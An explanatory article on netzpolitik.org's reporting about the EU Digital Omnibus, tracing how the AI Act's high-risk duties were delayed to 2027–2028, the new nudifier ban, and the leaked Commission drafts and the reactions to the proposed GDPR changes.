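# netzpolitik.org's coverage of the EU Digital Omnibus and the delay of the AI Act

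## netzpolitik.org, the two laws and the plan to simplify them

netzpolitik.org is a German-language news site on digital rights. Its newsroom is in Berlin, and its readers pay for most of it. In 2025 and 2026 it reported at length on the European Commission's attempt to simplify the EU's digital laws. At the centre of that attempt is the Digital Omnibus, a package of 19 November 2025 in which the Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to amend several laws at once. One part, the AI omnibus (COM(2025) 836), amends the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The other, the data omnibus (COM(2025) 837), amends the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, in German DSGVO), the cookie rules and other data laws.

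### The site and its coverage

The journalist Markus Beckedahl founded netzpolitik.org. Baito's *Netzpolitik.org*, a profile on a job platform, dates the start of its work to 2002, while the site's self-description, as reproduced in the company database Motherbase, gives 2004 as the year it began reporting. The self-description also mentions 16 permanent employees, plus freelancers. Beckedahl told the Luxembourg magazine forum (2016) that donations brought in four fifths of the site's income, and advertising and job notices the rest. The site still appeals for donations, and a banner above Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026), an article of 17 November, put the sum still missing at 472,621 euros.

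"We are not neutral", the editors write in the text that Motherbase copies, and they describe their outlet as one that stands up for fundamental rights and freedoms. This stance also shows in ordinary news articles. In June 2026 Ingo Dachwitz introduced an article on cookie banners by saying that the EU, having dealt with the AI Act, now wanted to raze ("schleifen") data protection as well. The same introduction granted that one proposal in the package would make life easier for users. The site's stance is likely to affect which subjects it covers and how it words its reports, so readers have good reason to check its account against the legal texts.

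It also often publishes official documents. In July 2015 Germany's federal prosecutor, Harald Range, notified Beckedahl and his colleague Andre Meister that he was investigating them for treason, after the site had published confidential plans of the domestic intelligence service. Range lost his post over the affair within days. Ten years later the site obtained drafts of both halves of the Digital Omnibus. A week before the official launch, Bodoky (2025) pointed readers to the drafts in *Digital Omnibus*, an explainer for the retailer Galaxus.

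The site collects its articles on the package under the tag *Digitaler Omnibus*. The eight newest as of November 2026 were published from May onward. Dachwitz wrote four of them, and Tomas Rudl and Anna Ströbele Romero covered the negotiations among the member states. Chris Köver, another editor, writes about biometric surveillance, an AI use that the AI Act regulates.

A list of related tags above the articles shows a count for each: data protection 23, DSGVO 21 and AI Act 9. These counts suggest that the site wrote much more about data protection than about the AI Act, and only one of the eight newest entries is about the AI Act. The counts are a rough measure, because one article can carry several tags and the omnibus tag is applied loosely, for example to a report on a Norwegian fine over data from the dating app Grindr. Timing also matters, since Parliament and Council settled the AI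 omnibus in the spring of 2026, while the data omnibus was still in the news in the autumn.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for AI systems according to the harm they could do. The Commission usually illustrates this with a four-level pyramid.

The top level covers practices that the Act bans outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour or reading employees' emotions at work. The second level covers high-risk AI systems, which are legal but subject to strict duties. A system can count as high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring, credit checks, policing or border control, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a toy, a lift or a medical device. Its provider must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so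 that a human can oversee it. The third level carries only transparency duties. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. All other systems, such as spam filters, fall into the lowest level, where the Act adds almost no duties.

General-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, fall outside the pyramid and have their own chapter. Their rules are easy to confuse with the high-risk rules. heise online's *EU Commission launches "Digital Package" with "Omnibus"*, published on the day of the proposal, says the postponement would mainly affect the rules for general-purpose models. *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, correctly states that it would mainly affect the high-risk rules.

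The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to start in stages:

| Original date | What was to start |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans; duty to ensure that staff understand AI ("AI literacy") |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; deadline for naming national authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring and policing; transparency duties |
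| 2 August 2027 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Industry and several governments wanted to move the dates in the last two rows. The high-risk duties are worded generally (a system must be "accurate" and "robust"), and companies were counting on harmonised standards to turn them into requirements an engineer can test. A company that follows such a standard may presume that it complies with the law.

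### The GDPR

The GDPR is older and reaches much further. The EU adopted it in 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information about a person who is directly or indirectly identifiable. A name qualifies, and a customer number or a location trail may too. Pseudonymised data are a borderline case. A hospital that replaces patients' names with codes and keeps the key can still trace each record back to a patient, so the records remain personal data for the hospital. It is harder to say whether they are also personal data for a research company that receives them without the key, and the data omnibus reopened that question.

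Anyone who uses personal data needs one of six legal grounds. An online shop can use a customer's address to deliver a parcel (contract), send a newsletter because the customer agreed to it (consent), and keep invoices because tax law requires it (legal obligation). Two further grounds cover emergencies and public tasks. The sixth, legitimate interest, is more flexible. The shop might rely on it to screen orders for fraud. It must have a real and lawful interest, the use must be necessary for that interest, and the customer's own interests and rights must not outweigh it. The shop doesn't have to ask the customer first, but the customer may object afterwards. Companies that train AI models on data from millions of people cannot realistically get consent from each one, so much of the later argument is about legitimate interest.

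The GDPR forbids the use of special categories of data, even on an ordinary legal ground, unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories include data about political opinions, health and sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone.

People also have a right of access, which lets them ask an organisation what data it holds about them and receive a copy, normally within a month and free of charge. They do not have to give a reason, and the Jacques Delors Centre notes that the EU's Court of Justice does not tie the right to any particular purpose. People can therefore use it for more than protecting their privacy. Turki gives the example of Uber drivers, who used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

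### Why the Commission wanted to simplify

The Commission produced digital laws rapidly in its previous term, but changed course soon after Ursula von der Leyen began her second term as president in December 2024. In Verfassungsblog's *European AI FOMO* (2026), the lawyers Felix Bieker and Katherine Nolan trace the change to two reports from 2024, one on the single market by the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta and one on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. Draghi argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States in productivity, largely because it had missed out on digital technology, and he counted the weight of regulation among the causes. A year later he went further and called for a "radical simplification of the GDPR", especially for training AI models, and for a pause in applying the AI Act. Party politics also played a part,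 as many leaders in von der Leyen's conservative party family thought the laws of her first term, especially the environmental ones, had gone too far, according to the Jacques Delors Centre.

On 11 February 2025, the European Commission undertook to cut administrative burdens by 2030, by at least 25% for companies in general and at least 35% for small and medium-sized ones. It set these targets in its work programme for the year, *Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025). techUK's *EU Commission Publishes its Work Programme for 2025* reported that the programme also promised a "fitness check" of all EU digital law by the end of 2025. By March 2026, the Jacques Delors Centre expected the Commission to adopt the check in the first quarter of 2027. The amendments therefore came more than a year before the planned review, which might have shown which of them were needed.

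The Commission's strongest argument for the digital package concerns the AI Act. Harmonised standards were late, and many governments were late in naming their supervisory authorities, so companies faced a fixed deadline for duties whose technical details nobody had yet written down. On data protection, the Commission argued that the law should incorporate a court ruling on pseudonymised data, that users were tired of cookie banners, and that AI developers needed clearer rules on the data they may use. It estimated that the whole package would save businesses €5 billion by 2029 and public administrations another €1 billion. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge, promised in a statement quoted by heise online that users' fundamental rights would "remain fully protected". Small firms have a real grievance, because understanding a law costs them almost as much as it costs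 a large company.

The savings estimates deserve less trust. The Jacques Delors Centre points out that the Commission counted what companies would save but not what anyone else would lose. One change frees companies from entering certain AI systems in a public EU database once they have judged for themselves that the systems are not high-risk. The Commission puts the saving at €100 per company, or €148,500 a year in total, which implies fewer than 1,500 companies. It put no figure on the loss to authorities and the public, who could have used the database to see where such systems are in use. A larger saving, €222.75 million a year, comes from dropping the duty to train staff in AI. Governments and the Commission are to encourage such training instead, presumably at some cost to themselves.

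The argument from missing standards supports only a later date for the high-risk rules. To justify redefining personal data, the Commission had to rely on its broader claims about legal certainty and innovation. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that, by July 2026, industry found the whole simplification drive too slow and digital-rights groups found it excessive.

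### What an omnibus is and how it becomes law

An omnibus is a single bill that amends many existing laws. The Commission proposed ten of them in 2025, on subjects from the environment to defence. The form is useful when the same small correction has to go into a dozen texts. It also allows speed, which critics object to. For the digital package, the Commission skipped a full impact assessment, arguing that the changes were targeted and technical. The Jacques Delors Centre thinks this could leave the resulting law open to challenge in court, because lawmakers who restrict a fundamental right must be able to show that the restriction is proportionate. The worry has some basis, since the EU's Ombudsman took the preliminary view that the Commission's shortcuts on an earlier omnibus about sustainability rules amounted to maladministration.

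An omnibus then goes through the same procedure as any other EU law. Only the Commission can propose a law, and it can withdraw a proposal at any time before adoption, as heise online's *EU Commission withdraws ePrivacy Regulation and AI Liability Directive* explains about two digital bills the Commission dropped in February 2025. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each work out a position and may rewrite the text as they like. Negotiators from both then meet the Commission in a trilogue to agree on a common version. Parliament must approve that version by a majority and the Council by a qualified majority, which normally means 55% of the member states with 65% of the EU's population. The law takes effect only after publication in the EU's Official Journal.

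Until then, the old law and its dates apply. The AI omnibus therefore had to complete all of these steps before 2 August 2026 to stop the high-risk rules from starting on time.

### The first articles of 2025

netzpolitik.org took up the subject before there was any omnibus for digital law. In March 2025 it reported an unlikely agreement between Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the European Parliament, and Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded the data protection organisation noyb. Both could accept a GDPR that asked less of small organisations and more of large platforms. The article added that the Commission meant to review its digital laws by the end of the year and might open up the GDPR in the process. Schrems returned to the theme in December, in an interview with Dachwitz (2025), in *Beim Datenschutz ist Deutschland inzwischen dem Silicon Valley näher als dem Rest der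 EU*. The GDPR could be reformed, he said there, only quite differently from the way the EU was planning it, and even conservatives supported his ideas. So the site did give space to people who wanted to change the GDPR, at least where the change would fall hardest on big companies.

Two more articles followed on 16 and 19 May. Digitale Gesellschaft (2025), a German digital-rights association, lists both. One has "simplify" in its title, and the other is about civil society's opposition to negotiations over European data protection. The occasion was the Commission's fourth omnibus, due on 21 May. According to *European Commission proposes GDPR simplification for small mid-cap enterprises*, by the law firm CMS, the omnibus was aimed at the GDPR's duty to keep a record of how one uses personal data. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees were already partly exempt. The Commission wanted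 to extend the exemption to companies with fewer than 750, except where their use of the data was likely to be high-risk.

Digitale Gesellschaft reprinted an open letter against this seemingly small change, signed by 108 organisations, academics, companies and other experts. They conceded that the rules can feel burdensome to small organisations acting in good faith, but argued that the harm data can do depends on the data and hardly at all on a company's headcount. Elisabeth Niekrenz, a member of the association, added that the record is a company's table of contents for its own data, and that a company without that overview will also fail to comply with the rest of the law. The signatories' main fear was that opening the GDPR would attract wider demands, including calls to legitimise invasive uses of personal data for AI training. Six months later, the data omnibus contained a new article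 on using personal data for AI training.

By September, Germany was having its own debate over data protection. In *Kommt der Kahlschlag?* ("Is the clear-cutting coming?"), Dachwitz (2025) examined the governing coalition's plans to reorganise data protection supervision "in the interest of the economy". The Social Democrats and the data protection commissioners of the federal states had put forward concrete proposals, while the Christian Democrats had not disclosed theirs. According to the Jacques Delors Centre, the German government also pushed for the limits on access requests that later appeared in the EU's data omnibus.

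## How calls to delay the AI Act became law

The campaign against the AI Act's timetable was already several months old when Germany was debating the supervision of data protection. Its supporters wanted to "stop the clock", meaning to postpone scheduled duties that did not yet apply. The Commission refused at first, but a delay of the high-risk rules became law in July 2026, fourteen months after the first calls. The specialist press reported the campaign's early steps, and netzpolitik.org explained the outcome in an article of 7 May 2026.

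### The campaign of 2025

German ministers were among the first to ask for a delay. Table.Media, a German political news service, reported in *AI Act* (2025) that on 27 May 2025 Karsten Wildberger, the federal digital minister, wanted more time for companies and thought some of the Act's provisions were already outdated. Bavaria's digital minister claims to have asked first. In a statement from the Bavarian state government (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2026), he recalled calling for a moratorium in May 2025, when people at best smiled at the idea.

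In early June the EU's telecommunications ministers met in Luxembourg. Wildberger said there that Germany was "very open to reviewing the extension of implementation deadlines", because technical standards were late, according to Table.Media. The Czech deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalírek, wanted the Commission to consider using an omnibus to change the Act, and to delay some of the parts not yet in force by another two years, according to heise online's *AI Regulation*. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reported in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that the Commission's technology chief also supported the idea of a delay. IAPP expected disagreement over how far the changes should go.

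Industry followed on 25 June, just before an EU summit. The US technology association CCIA urged the heads of state and government to get the Commission to stop the clock on the AI Act, Table.Media reported. CCIA argued, much like Wildberger, that central requirements would not be ready in time. Its members include Google and Meta, which had a more immediate reason to want a pause, because the duties for general-purpose models were due to start less than six weeks later.

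In early July 2025, the heads of large European companies asked in an open letter for a pause, and the Commission answered that there would be none. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned. But in October Denmark, which then held the Council presidency, publicly supported delaying the high-risk rules, and the Commission proposed a delay on 19 November.

Two explanations fit the timing, and both are probably true to some degree. The Commission may have yielded to pressure from companies and governments, and it may have acted because the standards still had not arrived and by November nobody could expect them in time for August 2026. In its own account, the Commission stresses consultation. Its *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2025), the German version of the proposal, reports more than 513 responses to a call for evidence on the digital package that closed on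 14 October. According to the proposal, respondents broadly agreed that some digital rules should be simpler to apply but differed over individual measures.

### Were the missing standards a good reason?

For software that screens CVs, a harmonised standard could specify which accuracy tests to run and how to document the results. A company can comply without such a standard, but then it has to invent and defend its own method, which an authority may later reject. Some products also need a certificate from an outside testing body, and governments were late in designating those bodies. The Commission warned that all this could raise the cost of compliance considerably and slow innovation.

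Opponents of a delay can point to the people the rules are meant to protect. A better-prepared rule in 2028 does not help an applicant whom a biased program rejects in 2027. Other laws, including the GDPR and bans on discrimination, still apply in the meantime, but they do not require the software's maker to test its training data or keep logs before selling the product. Without such records, applicants will often struggle to show that the program was at fault.

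A delay also affects behaviour. Companies that prepared early have paid for work that their competitors could put off, and every company learns that an EU deadline may move if enough people complain. Governments had until August 2025 to name their authorities. Several missed that date, and their lateness became one of the official reasons for relieving companies of their duties. Company experts also do much of the work in the committees that write standards, so a rule that no duties apply until the standards are finished would give them a reason not to hurry.

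There is still a good case for some delay, because a duty that few companies know how to meet protects people badly. But that case supports a delay only until the standards exist and companies have had time to apply them. It doesn't justify removing whole product groups from the Act, which Parliament and Council also did later.

The Commission was less convincing on fundamental rights. It expected no change in the Act's effect on them, because the proposal didn't change which systems the Act regulates or its substantive requirements. But a right that starts sixteen months later is less useful to anyone who needs it before then.

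### From a floating date to a fixed one

The November 2025 proposal closely followed the standards argument. It tied the start of the high-risk duties to a Commission decision confirming that companies had adequate support, in the form of standards, common specifications or guidelines. The duties would start six months after this decision for listed uses such as hiring and policing, and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even without a decision, they would start no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

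Parliament and Council removed the decision and kept the latest dates. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's proposal with the deal, lists this among the material changes. The final regulation, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets the dates in Article 113 of the amended Act.

Under the original Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants by their CVs, for example, would have had to meet the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. Under the Commission's version, if the Commission had confirmed on 2 February 2027 that the standards were ready, the duties would have started on 2 August 2027, a year later than under the original Act. Under the adopted text, they start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than the original date, however early the standards are ready. For a medical device with an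 AI safety component, the date moves by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Parliament and Council chose the longest delay that the Commission's proposal allowed. Under the proposal, any confirmation before 2 June 2027 would have brought the CV software under the rules sooner. In return, companies got a date they can plan around, whereas the proposal might have given them only six months' notice. The proposal would also have given the Commission considerable control over when a law passed by Parliament and Council began to apply.

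This choice also weakens the European Commission's excuse for skipping an impact assessment, which was that the proposal contained no policy options worth testing and comparing. A floating date and a fixed date are two such options, and they have different consequences for companies and job applicants.

For some systems the delay will last much longer than 16 months. A high-risk system that is on the market before the duties start has to meet them only if its maker significantly changes its design afterwards. The European Parliament and Council of the EU clarified that if one unit is sold in time, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. The original Act had a similar exemption with a cut-off in August 2026, so the delay extends it to systems launched between then and the new start date. If the CV software goes on sale in November 2027 and its design stays the same, the high-risk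 duties may never apply to it. Such software changes often, which should limit the effect, but much depends on which changes authorities will regard as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

### The failed trilogue and the deal

Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records 569 votes in favour, 45 against and 23 abstentions. The trilogue broke down at the end of April, although the large majority had made an agreement with the Council look likely.

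netzpolitik.org reported the failure in a separate article and came back to it on 7 May, the day after the negotiators had reached a provisional agreement during the night. Denis Glismann and Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, explained that the April talks had failed over industrial AI. Many machines and other products already have to meet safety rules for their own sector, and the negotiators could not agree how the AI Act's high-risk category should apply to them. The compromise was to limit the Act where a sector's rules contain comparable requirements for AI.

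The article opens with the site's own judgement that the EU wants to soften ("aufweichen") the AI Act. It also gives the Commission's reasons, less bureaucracy and more competitiveness, and reports the new dates correctly. It notes that both sides still had to confirm the deal formally.

### The ban on nudifier apps

One part of the deal made the Act stricter. The Commission had not proposed any new bans, but Parliament and Council added one on "nudifiers", apps that produce sexualised deepfakes. Köver and Glismann traced the ban to early 2026, when users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok created millions of such images within a few days without the consent of the people shown. EU law already required member states to criminalise the spread of some sexualised deepfakes. The new ban targets the companies that offer the tools.

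The ban in the final text covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. A separate provision covers material showing the sexual abuse of children. A provider breaks the law if the system's purpose is to produce such output, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain it without major technical changes and the provider has no adequate safeguards. The ban can therefore apply to an ordinary chatbot as well as a dedicated "nudifier", but an image generator that could in principle produce such pictures remains legal if its safeguards are good enough. netzpolitik.org's short description, a ban on applications that can be used to make sexualised deepfakes, leaves out the condition about safeguards.

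The site also quoted Ana Ornelas of the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance, who feared that restricting the ban to "identifiable persons" would create loopholes in enforcement. Her concern has a basis in the text of the law, which expressly exempts material that shows no identifiable person. A provider could argue that a face is too altered to recognise, and the victim would then have to prove otherwise. The rule on child abuse material has no such restriction. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

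### Registration, machinery and the Commission's new power

Parliament and Council rejected the Commission's plan to end the registration of AI systems that companies themselves judge not to be high-risk. Köver and Glismann reported that providers must still enter such systems in the EU database. The public entry will show which exemption the provider relies on, but companies no longer have to summarise why they consider the system harmless or list the countries where they sell it. They must still document their assessment, and authorities can ask to see it.

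Machinery is the largest exception. Under the original Act, an industrial robot whose AI stops the arm when a worker comes too close had to meet both the high-risk requirements and the EU's machinery rules. The amended Act moves machinery to a list of products to which hardly any of the Act's provisions apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

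In netzpolitik.org's May article, BEUC, the umbrella group of Europe's consumer organisations, objected that machines would drop out of AI supervision even though people could be harmed when they fail. Under the final text, machines do leave the direct reach of the AI Act. But the Commission must ensure a consistent level of protection, so whether consumers lose anything depends on requirements it has yet to write. The additions to the machinery rules are to be health and safety requirements, which may do little about harms such as discrimination.

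BEUC also objected to a clause that would apparently let the Commission take more AI systems out of the Act without a new legislative procedure, which it saw as a back door for deregulation. BEUC most likely meant the new Article 2(13), which is narrower. It lets the Commission limit particular duties for AI in regulated products only where the product's own safety law offers at least equivalent protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the first such acts by 2 August 2027. Parliament or Council can block each one within three months, and either can revoke the power altogether.

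So the Commission cannot exempt a product just because its makers find the Act burdensome. But the duties it may limit include nearly all the important ones, from risk management to human oversight, and the Commission is the first to judge what counts as equivalent. Parliament and Council would need a majority to stop it. BEUC's worry is reasonable, although its description is too strong.

A narrower definition of "safety component" also takes some AI out of the high-risk category. The term no longer covers AI that only assists users, saves energy or makes a product more convenient, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A program that reduces a lift's electricity use would normally be exempt from the high-risk duties, but one that controls the lift's brakes would not.

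The main differences between the proposal and the law are these:

| Subject | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses | 6 months after a Commission decision, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products | 12 months after a Commission decision, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
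| Systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | No registration | Registration with a shorter entry |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Governments and Commission encourage it | Companies must support it, with no guaranteed level |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Nudifier apps | No new ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
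| Machinery | Remains under the AI Act | Moves to the machinery rules |

The Commission had estimated that the AI omnibus would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. If that total was calculated on the same basis as the €222.75 million a year for ending the staff training duty, more than half of the savings would have come from abolishing a duty that Parliament and Council then kept in a weaker form.

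Other provisions passed with less public argument. Small mid-cap companies, which have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized firm, get some of the relief that smaller firms already had, such as simpler technical documentation. Developers and users of any AI system may process sensitive data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. The Commission's AI Office becomes the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model. It will also supervise AI inside very large online platforms. The Commission estimated that these tasks, as it had proposed them, would require 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff.

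### The final votes and the entry into force

Parliament approved the deal on 16 June 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the result as 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The compromise had less support than Parliament's own version had in March. The yes votes fell by 146 and the abstentions rose by 151, while the no votes rose by only 12. The totals do not show who changed position or why.

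The Council agreed on 29 June, and the presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. A note in the European Parliament's *Vereinfachung der Umsetzung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) confirms that its content is the same as what Parliament passed in June. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, the third day after publication and six days before the high-risk rules would have started. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) also gives 27 July as the date of entry into force.

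The rest of the timetable largely stayed the same. On 31 July, *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz* (Bergt, 2026), in the Berlin daily taz, covered the parts of the Act that would take effect in early August and mentioned the marking of AI images in its headline. New generative systems have had to mark their output since 2 August, while older ones had four more months to comply.

### Too much or too little

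Industry found the simplification drive too slow, digital-rights groups found it excessive, and both can cite the AI omnibus in support of their view. Companies got their delay but must still meet nearly all the original requirements when it ends. Consumer groups kept the registration duty and gained a ban, but the Act no longer applies directly to machinery.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems excessive and criticises the new law's changes as "more cosmetic than real", arguing that they only gave Brussels more time. This is largely right for the CV software, whose maker will face much the same duties in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026. If those duties were badly designed, delaying them does not improve them. The criticism is weaker for machinery, where lawmakers changed which law applies, and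 for nudifier apps, where they created a new prohibition.

The delay helps only if the standards are finished in the extra time. Parliament and Council wrote in the preamble that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready in due time, but they set no consequence if it doesn't. If the standards are late again, the duties will start without them unless the EU postpones the dates a second time.

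## The documents that netzpolitik.org published

In the weeks before 19 November 2025, netzpolitik.org put three unpublished documents online: a German government paper on simplifying the GDPR and the Commission's drafts of the AI omnibus and the data omnibus. MLex, a subscription news service on regulation, was the first to report on both the German paper and the planned GDPR changes. netzpolitik.org added the full texts, free to read.

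### What Germany asked for

The German government's *German proposal for simplification of the GDPR* (2025) is dated 23 October 2025 on its first page. The *Appendix to the position paper* (2026) from the Frankfurt School, a business school, gives this as the day netzpolitik.org published the proposal. That is almost certainly a mistake. In *Germany sets out two-stage plan to simplify EU's data protection law*, Brandstätter (2025) reported for MLex on 29 October on a paper "dated Oct. 23", and Table.Media had a copy by 31 October, according to its *GDPR* (2025). The copy on netzpolitik.org's server is in a folder for November uploads. Germany also had a position paper on the Data Act, the GDPR and the AI Act, which Table.Media described on 30 October and which was apparently a separate document.

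Germany wanted the Commission to proceed in two stages, with targeted changes in the Digital Omnibus and a broader debate about reform later. Its paper has 19 pages, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Some of its requests are modest, such as a change to the deadline for reporting serious data leaks. A company that discovers such a leak on a Friday evening normally has 72 hours, until Monday evening, to tell the authority. The interior ministry, which is responsible for data protection, considered this deadline a problem at weekends and preferred three working days. But heise online's *Data Protection* points out that Saturday counts as a working day in German law, so the company would gain only the Sunday.

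Germany went further in other proposals. It wanted to restrict abusive requests for access to personal data, and to let companies put privacy information on their websites instead of giving it to each person. It also wanted to make it easier for researchers to use data collected before anyone knew exactly what it would be used for. For AI, Germany proposed a "safe harbour", under which developers who met certain conditions could be sure they were complying with the GDPR.

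Alongside proposals to weaken the law, the paper included extra protection for young people and consumers, and easier access to sensitive data only in emergencies such as a pandemic. Germany also wanted the EU to examine a model with heavy duties for large companies and light ones for small firms, similar to the one Voss and Schrems had agreed on in March. The Frankfurt School rejects this model, raising much the same objection to size-based rules as the open letter of May.

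### Influence or agreement?

After reading the Commission's draft, noyb wrote that many of its changes seemed to be "a 1:1 copy" of the German demands. Both texts limit access requests, reduce duties to inform people and allow more time to report data leaks. In October, Germany had also called it crucial to write the EU court's ruling on pseudonymised data into the GDPR. In its *German Proposal on Drafting Language* (2026), which it sent to the Council in January, the German government welcomed the Commission's attempt to do so. The Frankfurt School's comparison leaves the German column blank for this item.

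But "copy" is too strong for the package as a whole. The Commission left out the German proposals for protecting young people, for a model with three levels of duties, and for certificates that software makers could obtain and their customers could rely on. On sensitive data it went further than Germany, with exceptions for AI training and for biometric identity checks. noyb itself summed up the German position as a massive reform, "but largely not now", and the Commission did not follow the advice to leave the larger questions for later.

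The timing also makes it unlikely that the Commission copied the German paper wholesale. The paper is dated 23 October, and the drafts leaked about two weeks later. noyb reports that some Commission departments had five working days to comment on more than 180 pages. Officials probably wrote much of that text before 23 October. They could have added single clauses quickly, though, and Germany may have made the same requests informally before then.

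German influence is most plausible for the limit on access requests. noyb attributes that change directly to Germany and says almost all governments that gave their views wanted the GDPR left unchanged. For pseudonymised data, a public court ruling is enough to explain the agreement, since both sides could have started from it independently.

The Frankfurt School states that the German paper fed into the package, but its evidence is hard to assess. Its German version says this happened "nach der Folgenabschätzung", which can mean either "according to the impact assessment" or "after" it. The English translation uses "following". The first reading would need a more precise reference, because the Commission carried out no full impact assessment, and the second gives no evidence of influence.

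Pressure may also have come from outside Germany. Schrems said in noyb's statement that the origin of the push was unclear and mentioned reports of American pressure. A year later, *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) described a massive lobbying campaign by large technology companies with support from Germany and Ireland. Duffy works for LobbyControl, a German group that monitors lobbying, and did the research with Corporate Europe Observatory. If companies lobbied Berlin and Brussels for the same changes, the two could have produced similar texts without copying each other.

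In the December interview with netzpolitik.org, Schrems explained the German position partly by domestic factors. He said that the GDPR's bad reputation was largely a German phenomenon, and that people there blamed data protection for the country's failure to digitise. He also blamed an industry of compliance advisers who, in his view, invent prohibitions that the GDPR does not contain. This is a campaigner's opinion, but it fits noyb's account that the German government stood almost alone.

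### The publication of the drafts

netzpolitik.org published both Commission drafts most probably on Friday, 7 November 2025. Its article announced the official proposal for "less than two weeks" later, which rules out any day before 6 November, and it appeared before the site's review of that week. The introduction called the plans a massive weakening of existing data protection and consumer rights.

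noyb's list of sources separates the two kinds of credit. It names MLex for the "original reporting", which was behind a paywall, and netzpolitik.org for the text. The text mattered because the argument was largely about wording. A reader who knew only that the Commission wanted to "clarify" sensitive data could not have told that one added word, "directly", would remove much of the protection.

### Twelve days of reactions

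noyb published a statement and a table of comments on the draft within days, and netzpolitik.org gave Schrems's criticism an article of its own. One of his examples concerned sensitive data. Under the draft, a woman who announces that she is pregnant would have kept the GDPR's special protection, but a woman whose employer works it out from other data would have lost it. Yet the second woman needs the protection more, because she doesn't know what her employer knows. On access requests, noyb warned that an employer could reject as "abusive" an employee's request for a record of hours worked, if she wanted it for a dispute over unpaid overtime.

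Some of noyb's warnings relied on a broad reading of the draft. It thought Google might be able to use data from any Android app to train its Gemini models, because the draft allowed access to a device on the ground of legitimate interest and also treated AI training as a legitimate interest. noyb called this a possible reading and admitted that parts of the draft were too unclear to interpret with confidence. It supported the aim of reducing the burden on small firms, and thought clearer rules on when a company must assess the risks of its data use could help them. But it wanted the Commission to remove most of the GDPR changes from the package.

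Lawyers wrote about the same drafts in a calmer tone. In its 13 November update, *Digital Omnibus*, the German law firm Heuking (2025) presented the drafts as targeted amendments to help businesses that face overlapping duties and deadlines. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, which credited netzpolitik.org for the documents, found the changes surprisingly far-reaching and joked in its headline that the digital EU was joining Switzerland. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, also issued a briefing on 13 November.

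An open letter from civil society appeared on the same day. The copy at the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre names 127 civil society organisations, trade unions and other defenders of the public interest, rounded to 120 in the headline. The centre credits the item to Dachwitz of netzpolitik.org and to European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups. The signatories accused the Commission of giving in to companies and governments that wanted lower standards for their own benefit. In the German version, posted by noyb (2025), they demanded that the Commission immediately stop all attempts to reopen the GDPR, the ePrivacy rules, the AI Act and other central digital rights, and that it consistently enforce existing laws. The letter cites an earlier joint letter on the omnibus, which EDRi hosts.

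Schrems wanted a different reform, a less strict position than the demand to reopen nothing. He told Dachwitz in December that few people opposed changes because they thought the law was perfect. He said opponents feared another lobbying battle like the one over the law's introduction, this time under worse conditions, and he considered that fear justified.

Amnesty International (2025), LobbyControl and other groups issued a joint press statement in Germany, also on 13 November, which puts the number of signatories at 128. Their main complaint was that the leaked drafts went far beyond the technical adjustments to the GDPR and the ePrivacy rules that the Commission had announced in the spring. Duffy, speaking for LobbyControl, called on the EU and the German government to resist the technology companies and enforce the digital rules. He argued that weak rules would make Europe more dependent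 on Google, Microsoft and Meta.

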